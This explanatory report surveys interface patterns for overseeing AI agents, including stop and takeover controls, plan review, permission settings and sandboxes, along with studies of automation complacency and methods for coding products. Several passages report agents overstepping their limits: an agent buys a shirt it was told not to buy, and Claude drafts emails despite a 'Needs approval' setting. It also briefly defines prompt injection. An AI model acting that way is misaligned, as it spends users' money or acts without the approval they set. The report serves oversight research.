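# Interface Design Patterns for Human Oversight of Autonomous AI Agents

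## AI agents and the ways people oversee them

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps, with tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. A person types a request in ordinary words, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out. Some requests take a minute, but long-horizon tasks, which have many steps that depend on one another, can run for hours or days while nobody watches closely.

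Human oversight is the usual answer to this worry. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it broadly as whatever lets people monitor an automated system, check its work, step in or overrule it. Most users do this on a screen, where they read a plan, skim a list of steps, click "allow" or "deny", or press stop. Designers reuse the same solutions across products, and these recurring solutions are called interface patterns. Whether a pattern helps depends partly on how agents work and partly on how people behave when they supervise a machine that is usually right.

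### The parts of an agent

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists features that most agents share: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over multiple steps, towards a goal that the user set. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) emphasizes that an agent's model chooses its own steps and tools, whereas an ordinary program follows a script. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an agent repeats a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the task is done or it needs something from a person.

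The model is the language model that reads the request and produces the next step. It needs tools to affect anything outside the conversation. In Anthropic's example of an agent that files travel expenses, a model without tools can read a hotel receipt but cannot submit it. The plan is a series of steps that the model writes and may revise as results come in. Agent memory is information that the agent keeps between tasks, including what it has inferred about the user. The environment is the product and machine in which the agent runs, along with the files, websites and accounts it can reach. Anthropic also names a harness as a component, meaning the instructions and guardrails that surround the model, such as an instruction to flag any expense over $100.

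A supervisor has to think about all of these, because a good model does not make up for a careless setup. The same agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone, and its mistakes have different consequences. IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy, which people tend to confuse. Action-space is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it can choose its own way to the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much a human is involved. An agent that can only search a database, but can choose how to search it, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. An agent with a company credit card and a detailed procedure to follow has a large action-space but little autonomy. Agents that operate a whole computer by clicking and typing have a very large action-space almost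 by default, since they can do nearly anything on that machine that a person could.

### A flight booking, from goal to result

*Agentic AI turns searches to sales*, an article in the trade paper Travel Weekly, describes how one of the paper's reporters used the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser to book a particular Southwest Airlines flight. The reporter had already logged in to the airline's site. The agent selected the fare class, filled in the reporter's personal details and chose the flight, then paused so that the reporter could check the booking. Once the reporter approved, the agent paid with the credit card stored in the reporter's frequent-flyer account, and a confirmation email arrived moments later.

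The reporter's first chance to exercise control came before the agent did anything, because the reporter had asked for a pause. Other products build this step into the interface. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user of its browser agent sees a plan, checks that the agent has understood the request and the user's personal information, and then clicks "Start Task". In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh call everything a user does at this stage "steering", which covers correcting the plan, supplying context, setting a budget, closing off folders or services, and deciding which actions will need approval.

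While the agent works, the user can watch, answer approval prompts (requests to allow or deny an action before it runs), stop the agent, or take over (assume direct control of the browser, file or step the agent was working on). Products differ in which steps they leave to the user. Comet's agent completed the payment once the reporter had agreed. Google tells users that its agent may leave it to them to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account, and that it aims to ask for confirmation before it sends messages, submits web forms or changes their data.

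After the agent books a flight, the user can compare the confirmation email with the request, read whatever record the agent left, and try to repair any damage. Passi and Singh call this post-hoc auditing. By then the airline has been paid, so if the date is wrong, the remedy depends on its cancellation terms.

All of this assumes that someone is present. Google's Gemini Spark, an agent that can work through the user's own browser, may switch to a remote browser if the user closes their laptop. Google notes that the task can then continue, at least until a website requires a sign-in. In *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, Google warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action during a scheduled task, and advises against scheduling anything important or sensitive.

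A booking can go wrong even when the request was clear. Passi and Singh attribute this to what they call the goal-plan-execution gap. The model turns a goal into a plan, then the agent turns the plan into clicks and payments, and each step can introduce an error. "Get me to Chicago for Friday" might become a plan to fly on Friday, even though the traveller has a meeting that morning. Or the plan might be right and the agent might pick the wrong airport from a drop-down list. Someone who delegates a task like this also gives the agent discretion, because the agent settles questions that the request left open. Checking that every click worked would catch the wrong airport only by luck, and would never catch the misunderstanding about Friday.

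### Safeguards in the system, the infrastructure and the interface

A developer can try to prevent bad purchases by working on the agent itself. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, call such measures system-level safeguards. They include training a model to refuse certain requests and monitoring for prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Trained refusal is the simplest of these, and AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT's agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. This safeguard doesn't depend on the user noticing a problem, but users can't see or adjust it, and it protects only against risks the developer anticipated.

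Agent infrastructure consists of systems outside any single agent that govern how agents deal with others. It includes agent IDs, which let a website or bank tell which agent it is dealing with, and technical schemes that prove a person delegated a given authority. In a case from Fortune (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, and a charge appears anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. Better training might have prevented the purchase, but it would not settle the dispute afterwards, which requires evidence that spans all three companies.

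The third place for a safeguard is the user interface, and a stop button is the obvious example. Feng and colleagues, who drew six interface patterns from 22 existing systems, point out that earlier proposals for governing agents mostly targeted the system or the infrastructure, although interface regulation is well established outside AI. Marketing emails in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Canada must include a one-click unsubscribe button. Accessibility law requires interfaces that people with visual or motor impairments can operate, and privacy law requires consent and opt-out controls.

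Interface rules are attractive because they also impose requirements on the system behind the screen. A legal duty to show an unsubscribe button, for example, works only if the sender keeps a mailing list from which addresses can be removed. A stop button requires more. Its signal has to reach the agent wherever it is running, which may be a remote browser on a company's server, and stop any subagents working in parallel on parts of the job. Someone has to decide what happens to the action under way. Feng and colleagues list the options as aborting at once or finishing the current step, and ask how to roll back work safely once the user has taken over. An agent that aborts a flight booking between submitting the payment and receiving the airline's reply leaves the traveller unsure whether a ticket exists. A rule requiring a stop button therefore also requires an agent that can halt cleanly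 and report where it halted.

That works well where one company controls both the screen and the systems behind it. It works less well in the shirt example, because a button in the agent's window cannot make a retailer and a payment service keep matching records. An interface rule could at most push the agent's provider to keep its own part in order. A developer could also comply with the rule by shipping a stop button that closes the window but leaves the task running, and a regulator who looked only at the screen would not know.

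### Four conditions of effective oversight

Even if the button halts the agent every time, the traveller may not press it at the right moment. Passi and Singh address this problem with a framework in which effective oversight has four components.

- Knowledge: the user understands adequately what the agent can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the user can see and interpret enough of the work, including intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as the final output.
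- Control: the user can direct the work in a meaningful way, for instance by limiting tools and data, requiring confirmation or forbidding a course of action.
- Timely intervention: the user can pause, redirect, revise, roll back or shut down the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three. For example, a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest fare to Chicago, expecting to change the return date later, and the agent finds a fare that permits no changes. To stop the purchase, the traveller has to know that an agent may satisfy the stated condition and miss an unstated one. The screen has to show the fare rules before the agent pays, in words that a hurried person will understand. The agent also has to wait at that point, or the chance to stop it will pass in a second or two. If the screen shows only "Booking your flight…" and a stop button, the traveller cannot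 tell that there is a reason to press the button, however well it works.

Passi and Singh say that builders of the agents they observed favour intervention, and sometimes control, over knowledge and observation. They say this is mostly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done, and because the market rewards products that finish the job without interrupting. They also argue that users carry too much of the burden of oversight. The four components make a good checklist for designers, and they explain why a product can have many buttons and still be hard to supervise. They are less useful as a standard because their definitions rely on the words "adequate", "sufficient", "meaningful" and "timely", and the framework sets no threshold for any of them.

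### Overreliance and the ironies of automation

A traveller may not read the information on the screen, even when all the right information is there. In *Overreliance on AI*, a literature review for Microsoft, Passi and Vorvoreanu use "overreliance" to mean that people start accepting incorrect AI outputs. Microsoft's guidance for designers attributes this mainly to the product, which typically makes errors hard to spot. That is a useful corrective to blaming careless users, but automation research from long before language models suggests that better displays will not fully solve the problem.

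*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problems with having people supervise automation. It deals with industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge considered this arrangement close to unworkable. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also monitor a system poorly if it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

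Taking over is harder still. An operator who has been controlling a process has a mental picture of its current state, which takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has only been watching lacks this picture, is out of practice, and has to act when something unusual has already gone wrong. The central irony is that as automation becomes more advanced, more may depend on the person, who gets less and less preparation for taking over.

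Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported an experiment in which forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing the routine's failures.

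This work found a difference between steady and varying reliability, and the steady group included people whose automation was consistently poor. Citing it as proof that reliable machines make careless supervisors, as people often do, is therefore slightly inaccurate. However, studies summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency towards complacency, did find complacency more likely with highly reliable systems. In one of them, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people doing the job by hand.

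In another result at least as relevant to agents, the 1993 experiment found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whatever the automation's reliability. They did worse when they had other tasks. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise found across many studies that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow an imperfect decision aid's wrong advice or miss problems it fails to flag. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias either.

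People delegate a task such as booking a flight so that they can do something else. Their attention is then divided, as it was in the simulator when monitoring failed, and this is a stronger reason to expect overreliance on agents than any general claim about human laziness. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to agents and argue that prolonged use also weakens the skills people need for oversight. They consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, often when a plan is already under way.

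The comparison with industrial plants is limited, though, because most of a flight booking can easily be paused. Bainbridge herself recommends shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap. The hard cases are those like an aircraft in flight, which someone must stabilise because nobody can switch it off. Until the payment goes through, a booking agent can sit idle for an hour with little consequence beyond a possible change in the fare, and the traveller can use that hour to work out what it has been doing. The agent's designer can choose where those pauses fall, which a cockpit designer mostly cannot.

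## How to catalogue interface patterns from existing products

Agent designers put such pauses in different places and combine them with different plans, logs and buttons. A catalogue of interface patterns describes these choices in common terms, so that people can compare products and legislators can name what a law should require. Researchers make one by examining many products, noting what each offers the user and grouping the notes. The result depends on which products they chose, whether they used them or only read about them, and what they counted as a single item.

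### From screenshots to six patterns

Feng and colleagues gathered candidates from research papers, product releases and open-source projects, and kept the systems that met four criteria:

- The system is publicly available. One that outsiders cannot use still qualifies if a paper, blog post or video documents its functions in detail.
- It is interactive software, which the user can operate continuously through a graphical interface or a command line.
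- It works in several steps, planning, reasoning and acting over at least two of them.
- It calls tools or carries out actions that a language model could not perform alone.

This requirement is fairly easy to meet. A tool that searches the scientific literature and writes up the results meets it, and so does an agent that operates a whole computer.

Three authors split the analysis. They read the papers, watched the demos and tried the systems themselves where they could, taking screenshots of individual interface elements. They collected the screenshots on a shared online whiteboard, gave each a short label for its function, and clustered those with similar functions. They discussed the labels at weekly meetings, then merged the clusters into six patterns by looking for similar functions that recurred across systems.

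Merging similar controls into one pattern leaves out much of their detail, as the takeover pattern shows. In Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, the user hovers over the agent's virtual browser to take control. ChatGPT agent has a takeover option in a menu. Cocoa, a research tool for scientific work, has a toggle that assigns each step of a plan to the agent or the user. In Orca, an experimental browser, the user hovers over the agent's cursor. These controls differ, but each lets a person take work back from the agent, so the catalogue lists them as one pattern.

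The table lists all six patterns. Its examples come from Feng and colleagues, except the one about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026).

| Pattern | What it gives the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step trace of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions, to follow live or afterwards | Claude Code shows summarised reasoning and a to-do list |
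| Mechanisms for control transfer | Ways to pause or stop the agent, and to take over its environment or a step of its work | Cocoa has a toggle that assigns a step to the agent or the user |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision while the agent handles sensitive information, with less of that information collected | ChatGPT agent stops taking its regular screenshots |
| Customizable rule-based governance | Rules for how the agent acts and when it must seek approval | In the code editor Cursor, the user's rules override a setting that lets the agent approve its own actions |
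| Inspectable and editable agent memory | A way to read, correct, delete and add to what the agent has stored, including what it has inferred | Gumbo, a research system that learns about its user from screen activity, has a memory that the user can browse and edit |
| Sandboxes for agents with low-level environmental control | A clear sign that the agent is working in a confined environment, and information about whether the confinement is holding | Operator shows a virtual sandboxed browser |

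The paper's appendix lists the 22 systems. Six are for coding, five for general productivity and four for using the web. Scientific research and computer use have two each, and the remaining three are for design, data analysis and work with multi-agent systems. Nine are described in academic papers, including Cocoa and the browser agent CowPilot, which members of the team helped to build. Research prototypes are worth including because they contain ideas that companies have not adopted, but they also mean that the "22 existing systems" are not all widely used products. The sample also includes none of the business-automation platforms sold by companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow.

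### How far to trust the six

Feng and colleagues presented this work at a workshop of the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and they call the six patterns a starting point. The method is sensible for finding candidate patterns but much weaker for measuring what agents offer.

The authors report no measure of agreement, so readers can't tell how reliably they coded. Their weekly meetings could correct only some kinds of error. If two people had labelled the same button differently, a discussion would probably have settled it. But if the one person examining a product had missed a setting three menus down, the group would have had no screenshot of it to discuss.

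The authors also give no counts. They write that many systems display their sandbox and few communicate its health, but a reader can't tell how many systems had watch mode. This gap matters because they advise regulators to start with the patterns developers have least reason to build. Counting would have been difficult, though, because the sample includes Operator, OpenAI's deep research tool and ChatGPT agent as three systems, although OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes the last as a combination of the other two.

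Some of the definitions need work before others can apply them. Two patterns have different names in the main text and the appendix. The change from "inspectable" to "browsable" memory hardly matters. The change from "customizable rule-based governance" to "customizable approval-seeking conditions" matters more, because a rule such as "never write to this folder" fits the first name but arguably not the second.

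Watch mode is the worst case because it combines two functions that can occur separately. It requires the user to supervise the agent on a sensitive page, and it reduces the data the agent captures there. ChatGPT agent does both. Gumbo, also cited as an example of watch mode, filters sensitive information out of its record of the user's screen, which requires no supervision. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes watch mode only as a requirement for user supervision on certain sites. A count of products with "watch mode" could therefore include privacy filters, supervision requirements or both.

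The sandbox pattern has a different flaw. Its definition includes information about the sandbox's health, which the paper reports is rare. The definition is therefore partly a proposal for how interfaces should look, and anyone who applies it strictly would give almost every product only partial credit.

Products also change after the screenshots are taken. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer complained that ChatGPT Work was no substitute for the old Agent Mode. It could open LinkedIn but offered no takeover and no way to hand over the browser for a login. Another customer guessed from a redirected link that OpenAI was discontinuing the agent. These are customers' impressions, and they may have overlooked the control, so anyone repeating the study should check whether ChatGPT agent still has its takeover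 option. OpenAI has closed other products quickly. PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* reports that the company ended its standalone browser after less than nine months.

Each catalogue entry needs a date, a product version and a saved screenshot. Feng and colleagues worry that developers will drop oversight controls for convenience or under market pressure, and only dated entries would show this.

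### Cataloguing permissions, security mechanisms or whole products

Feng and colleagues used a visible piece of an interface as their basic unit. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, used a permission and traced it from the user's choice to the agent's behaviour. They selected 21 proposed permission systems from 30 candidates and classified each by how the user states a policy, how the system turns that policy into internal rules, and how it enforces them. They then examined five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes.

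For the commercial agents, they used a walkthrough. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account, explored the menus, and granted a few permissions, such as access to a Gmail account made for the purpose. They gave each agent a task and repeated it in a new session under every available setting. Finally, they revoked the permission and tried the task again to see whether the revocation had worked.

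This revealed behavior that screenshots could not show. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the request was tagged as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this on at least three occasions in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A screenshot of the settings menu would have suggested that the approval rule worked. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw a folder permission from an old session, and the session still had access if the user reopened it.

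Comparing the proposals with existing products also revealed a gap. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, while most of the commercial agents offered some such control. The survey is detailed but narrow. Its five commercial agents come from two companies, and it leaves out traces and memory. The first author did most of the classifying, with periodic feedback from the second.

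Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins for security mechanisms that involve a person, and sorted the mechanisms into five categories. Sixteen of the 21 production systems let users set boundaries on files, networks or tools, 15 prompt for approval while the agent runs, and 14 accept written policies. None has users label data as trusted or untrusted, and by their count none uses "intent anchoring", an automatic check of the agent's actions against the user's original request.

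Wang and colleagues divide their categories into useful subcategories. For example, they code an approval prompt by what it covers, what triggers it, which answers it accepts and how much information it gives the user. This lets them distinguish a prompt that shows only a command from one that shows line-by-line changes to a file, which a single "approval" code would not. However, the categories are organised around security, so stop buttons and editable memory have no category of their own. Two researchers independently coded a random 20% of the papers and systems and reconciled their codes. One then coded the rest, with spot checks by the other. Their description of the procedure doesn't include an agreement figure.

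Wang and colleagues relied on public documentation for the production systems, and the zero for intent anchoring illustrates the risk of doing so. When Michael and Roesner asked Claude why it had created the draft without approval, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. If that is right, a commercial product was doing something close to intent anchoring weeks after Wang and colleagues' April 2026 cut-off. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and the feature may have been new. Even so, researchers are unlikely to find a mechanism in public documentation if the company has not told its users about it.

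The *AI Agent Index* catalogues whole products. For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 fields of information on each of 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025, from public sources and correspondence with developers. Thirteen of the agents are enterprise platforms, which Feng and colleagues' sample does not include. Of these catalogues, only the Index shows that 20 of the 30 agents document a way to pause or stop, and that four run autonomously with no documented stop option.

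Staufer and colleagues did two things that other cataloguers should copy. They assigned annotators to groups of fields, so that a person judging stop controls could apply one standard to all 30 agents. They also used "None" for a confirmed absence and "None found" for a lack of public information. They marked 227 of the 1,350 entries "None found".

They did not test how the agents behave, though. They describe Perplexity's Comet as offering no way for the user to be involved once a task is running, yet Comet paused for a check before paying when a Travel Weekly reporter used it to book a Southwest flight. Perhaps the versions differed, or perhaps an instruction in the reporter's request made Comet pause, even though no menu offers that option. Some fields also omit information relevant to oversight. The memory field, for example, records what types of memory an agent has but not whether the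 user can edit them.

The AI Agent Index, though careful, classifies one agent inconsistently. Its website lists Browser Use under enterprise agents, while Staufer and colleagues' paper counts it among the five browser agents. Because they published every entry, outsiders can find and report the inconsistency. Outsiders can't check the six patterns this way because Feng and colleagues did not publish how they coded each system.

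### Coding one product: Claude Code

A researcher who wants counts has to turn the six descriptions into a coding rule. The first step is to split each pattern into elements that someone can check. Control transfer, for instance, becomes "can pause or stop" and "can take over". The rule can then be short:

- Present: an ordinary user has every element, without switching on a special mode.
- Partial: the user has some of the elements, or has them all only in an optional mode.
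- Absent: the coder has searched the menus and documentation, run a suitable task, and found none of the elements.

A fourth mark, "unclear", covers cases where the documents contain no relevant information and the coder has not yet run a test. The coder should replace it after testing.

The next table applies the rule to Claude Code, using Staufer and colleagues' published sample entry and the details in Wang and colleagues' design space. It is a first pass based on documents that describe the product as it was between December 2025 and April 2026.

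| Pattern | Evidence | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | Summarised reasoning, a to-do list, and the text of each command that needs approval | Present |
| Control transfer | The user can pause or stop at any time; neither source describes a takeover control | Partial |
| Watch mode | Neither source mentions one | Unclear |
| Rules | The user can set which actions the agent may take, must ask about or may not take | Present |
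| Memory | Text files that a user can open and change; neither source establishes that they hold everything the agent has inferred | Partial |
| Sandbox | An optional sandbox limits the files and network that commands can reach; neither source describes a health indicator | Partial |

Several of these codes could easily have gone the other way. A strict coder might mark the trace "partial" because it shows only a summary of the reasoning, so the codebook should state whether summaries count. Takeover is harder to code because a programmer can always open the same files and type the same commands as the agent, which looks like direct control of the task environment. But the agent may still be working and may overwrite the programmer's changes. A workable rule is to count takeover only if the agent stops while the person works and can resume from the changed state.

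Of all the codes, "present" for rules most needs testing, given what happened with Claude's email drafts. A coder should set a rule, give the agent a task that would break it, and repeat this in several fresh sessions, because the agent's behavior may vary between runs.

### Measuring agreement between two coders

The second coder should examine the product from scratch. If both coders work from the first coder's screenshots, their agreement shows only that they label the same screenshots the same way, and the second coder can't catch a control that the first overlooked. Each coder should also finalize their codes before the two discuss them.

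The simplest measure of agreement between two coders is the share of products they code the same way, but this can overstate their reliability when a pattern is rare. Staufer and colleagues found some form of watch mode in five of 30 agents. Two coders who each picked five agents at random and marked the rest "absent" would agree on about 72% of the 30 by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For example, two coders might judge whether control transfer is present, partial or absent in 30 products. The first marks 15 present, 8 partial and 7 absent, and the second marks 14, 9 and 7. They give the same code to 23 products, or 77%. Multiplying the two coders' shares for each code and adding the results gives the chance agreement,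 which is (15×14 + 8×9 + 7×7) ÷ 900, or about 0.37. Kappa is then (0.77 − 0.37) ÷ (1 − 0.37), or about 0.63.

In ordinary kappa, a disagreement between "present" and "partial" counts as much as one between "present" and "absent". Weighted kappa can give half credit for neighbouring codes. If all seven disagreements in the example were between neighbouring codes, weighted kappa would be about 0.73. The coders should choose which version to use before they see the results.

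In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had three people independently label 120 agent tools by what each tool does and what it affects. Agreement was 0.88 for the type of action and 0.89 for the other two labels, measured with statistics that allow for more than two labellers. That is high, but the labellers all read the same short text about each tool. People who explore a live product by different routes will probably agree less often.

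Staufer and colleagues report that their annotators had to resolve discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries (under 3%). This rate isn't comparable with kappa because a second annotator reviewed each entry, and it is easier to accept a plausible entry than to write the same one independently.

Coders should calculate kappa separately for each pattern, because a pooled figure can hide one bad definition among five good ones. If kappa were much lower for watch mode than for the other patterns, the definition would probably be the cause, with one coder looking for supervision and the other for reduced data capture. The coders would then have to split the pattern in two and code every product again, since discussing individual products further would not fix the definition.

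## Letting people change the plan before the agent starts

The first pattern in Feng and colleagues' catalogue includes a visible plan, which the user can follow as the agent works. In plan review, the user can also edit, reorder or delete the proposed steps, and the agent starts only when the user accepts the result. Fixing a line in a plan takes seconds, whereas fixing a finished task may mean running it again or, for a flight booking, asking the airline for a refund. But plan review only helps if the user notices the mistake, and experiments suggest that people often don't.

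### How Magentic-UI and Cocoa handle plans

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, writes code and handles files. After the user types a task, a lead agent called the Orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear. Otherwise it writes a list of steps, each with a title, some detail and the name of the sub-agent that will do it. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in the chat box, or have the Orchestrator write a new plan. Execution begins when the user presses the accept button or types "accept". If the agent later needs a new plan, the user has to approve that one too.

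The steps are in ordinary English. A plan written as a Python program would be more flexible, but many users couldn't read or correct it. Correcting a plan is useful even when the request was clear. In one of the team's examples, a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop and the agent plans to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can change that step.

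The research tool Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan inside the user's own document. A researcher highlights a question in their project notes and picks one of several proposed plans. They can then edit it like any other bulleted list and use a toggle to assign some steps to themselves. For example, they might leave a paper search to the agent but choose the papers it starts from. If an edit makes the later steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces them. The agent runs the plan one step at a time or straight through, pausing at any step assigned to the researcher. The researcher can also change the plan after seeing the first results, which suits work where later steps depend on what earlier ones find.

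### What their evaluations found

Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with simulated users, played by language models, on 162 questions that can require web browsing, file reading or code. The agent completed 30.3% of them alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question. It completed 42.6% with a simulated user that had no plan but ran on a stronger model than the agent did.

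These are large gains, but they don't show how much plan review contributed. The simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck, and supplied the final answer if the agent didn't give one. The user with the solution plan supplied the answer in 18% of tasks, and few real users have a written solution to work from.

The team also watched twelve people use the system for an hour each. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences, and several said this was easy. Five said the plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step, and three complained that the agent hadn't incorporated their changes.

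In Cocoa's lab study, sixteen researchers worked on unfinished questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat window connected to the same agent. They rated how easily they could steer each system, giving Cocoa a median of 4 out of 5 and the chat a 3, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed (33%) and reassigned 15.

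The chat lacked both an editable plan and Cocoa's tools for rerunning steps and correcting their outputs, so the study can't isolate the effect of editing a plan, as Feng, Pu and colleagues acknowledge. It may also understate how often people would choose to do steps themselves. In the lab, most participants left nearly everything to the agent, some out of curiosity and others because they were short of time. Seven of them later used Cocoa for a week on real projects and did more of the work themselves, particularly strategic decisions and close reading.

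### Whether reviewing a plan leads to well-placed trust

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, with 248 people and six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The four groups of participants differed in whether they could edit the agent's plan and whether they could correct each action as the agent carried it out. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct. They scored every plan from 1 to 5.

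After seeing or editing a plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. He et al. counted this trust as well placed if a participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. Each range in the table covers the groups to which its column applies.

| Task | Score of the agent's plan | Average score where users could edit | Well-placed trust, all four groups |
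|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–27% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11–21% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% |
| Weekday alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 80–97% |
| Return flight | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 82–90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 75–85% |

Averaged over the six tasks, participants' trust was well placed about 50% of the time, whether or not they could edit the plans. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 50%, since half the plans were good. The results for each task suggest that many participants came close to doing this.

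The measure compares trust with the quality of the plan rather than the agent's results, and the two could differ widely. The credit card plan scored only 3, yet the agent completed that task 78% of the time without any human involvement. The plan for the trip to Japan scored 5, but the agent usually chose an unsuitable itinerary and succeeded only 6% of the time. A participant who predicted both outcomes correctly would have been counted as wrong both times. When He and colleagues instead compared trust with actual results, leaving out plans that users had made worse, trust was well placed in about 65% of cases in all four groups. The main finding that involving people in planning did not make them better judges therefore still holds.

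Editing did help with the currency task. The agent had put both exchanges into one step, and because the system turned each step into a single action, the second exchange never happened. Splitting the step fixed this, but success rose only from zero to between 10% and 13%.

Editing made the television repair plan and all three good plans worse. A plan that already scores 5 can't improve, so some decline was likely, but it also lowered success on the alarm task from around 90% to 75% in one editing group and 82% in the other. People could not see what action a step would lead to, so they had trouble telling harmless edits from damaging ones. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action beside each step.

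The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and the rule of one action per step was specific to this system. Newer agents should write fewer plans with such obvious flaws, so users should have less to fix, but the remaining mistakes are probably harder to see.

### A sound plan with a missing assumption

One of the tasks in the twelve-person Magentic-UI study shows how this can happen. A family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, wants to know how much it would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, compared with day tickets for four visits. A reasonable plan would be:

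1. Find the price of annual passes for the family.
2. Find the price of day tickets for the family.
3. Multiply the day-ticket total by four and subtract the price of the passes.

There is nothing here to correct, but the aquarium has separate prices for Washington residents, and the request doesn't include where the family lives. Suppose, with invented prices, that the passes cost $350 and a day's tickets cost the family $110, or $80 for residents. Four visits then cost $440 at the standard price or $320 at the resident price. The passes save a visiting family $90 but cost a local family $30 more than day tickets. If the agent uses the standard price, it will give a local family the wrong advice even though its arithmetic is correct.

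*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that only two of the twelve participants in these sessions noticed that the agent had assumed they were not Washington residents. Magentic-UI prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Neither managed to get the resident price.

Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the task gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so a stricter count might have found more wrong answers. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to handle this differently, such as by using the average or only weekend prices, so any agent would have had to ask them which to use.

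### When the agent should ask a clarifying question

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies research agents by whether they ask about a gap like this, state an assumption and carry on, or fail to notice it. Asking gets the right information but makes the user wait and reply. A stated assumption requires almost no effort from the user, but it works only if they read it.

*LHAW* (2026), a study of vague requests in long tasks, recommends asking only when the information is worth more than the interruption. In the invented example, if the family is equally likely to be local or visiting, guessing "visiting" has a 50% chance of wasting $30 of the family's money, an expected loss of $15. The family can answer "Do you live in Washington?" in a few seconds, so the agent should ask. It shouldn't ask whether the family wants the answer in a table, because a wrong guess about that would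 do little harm.

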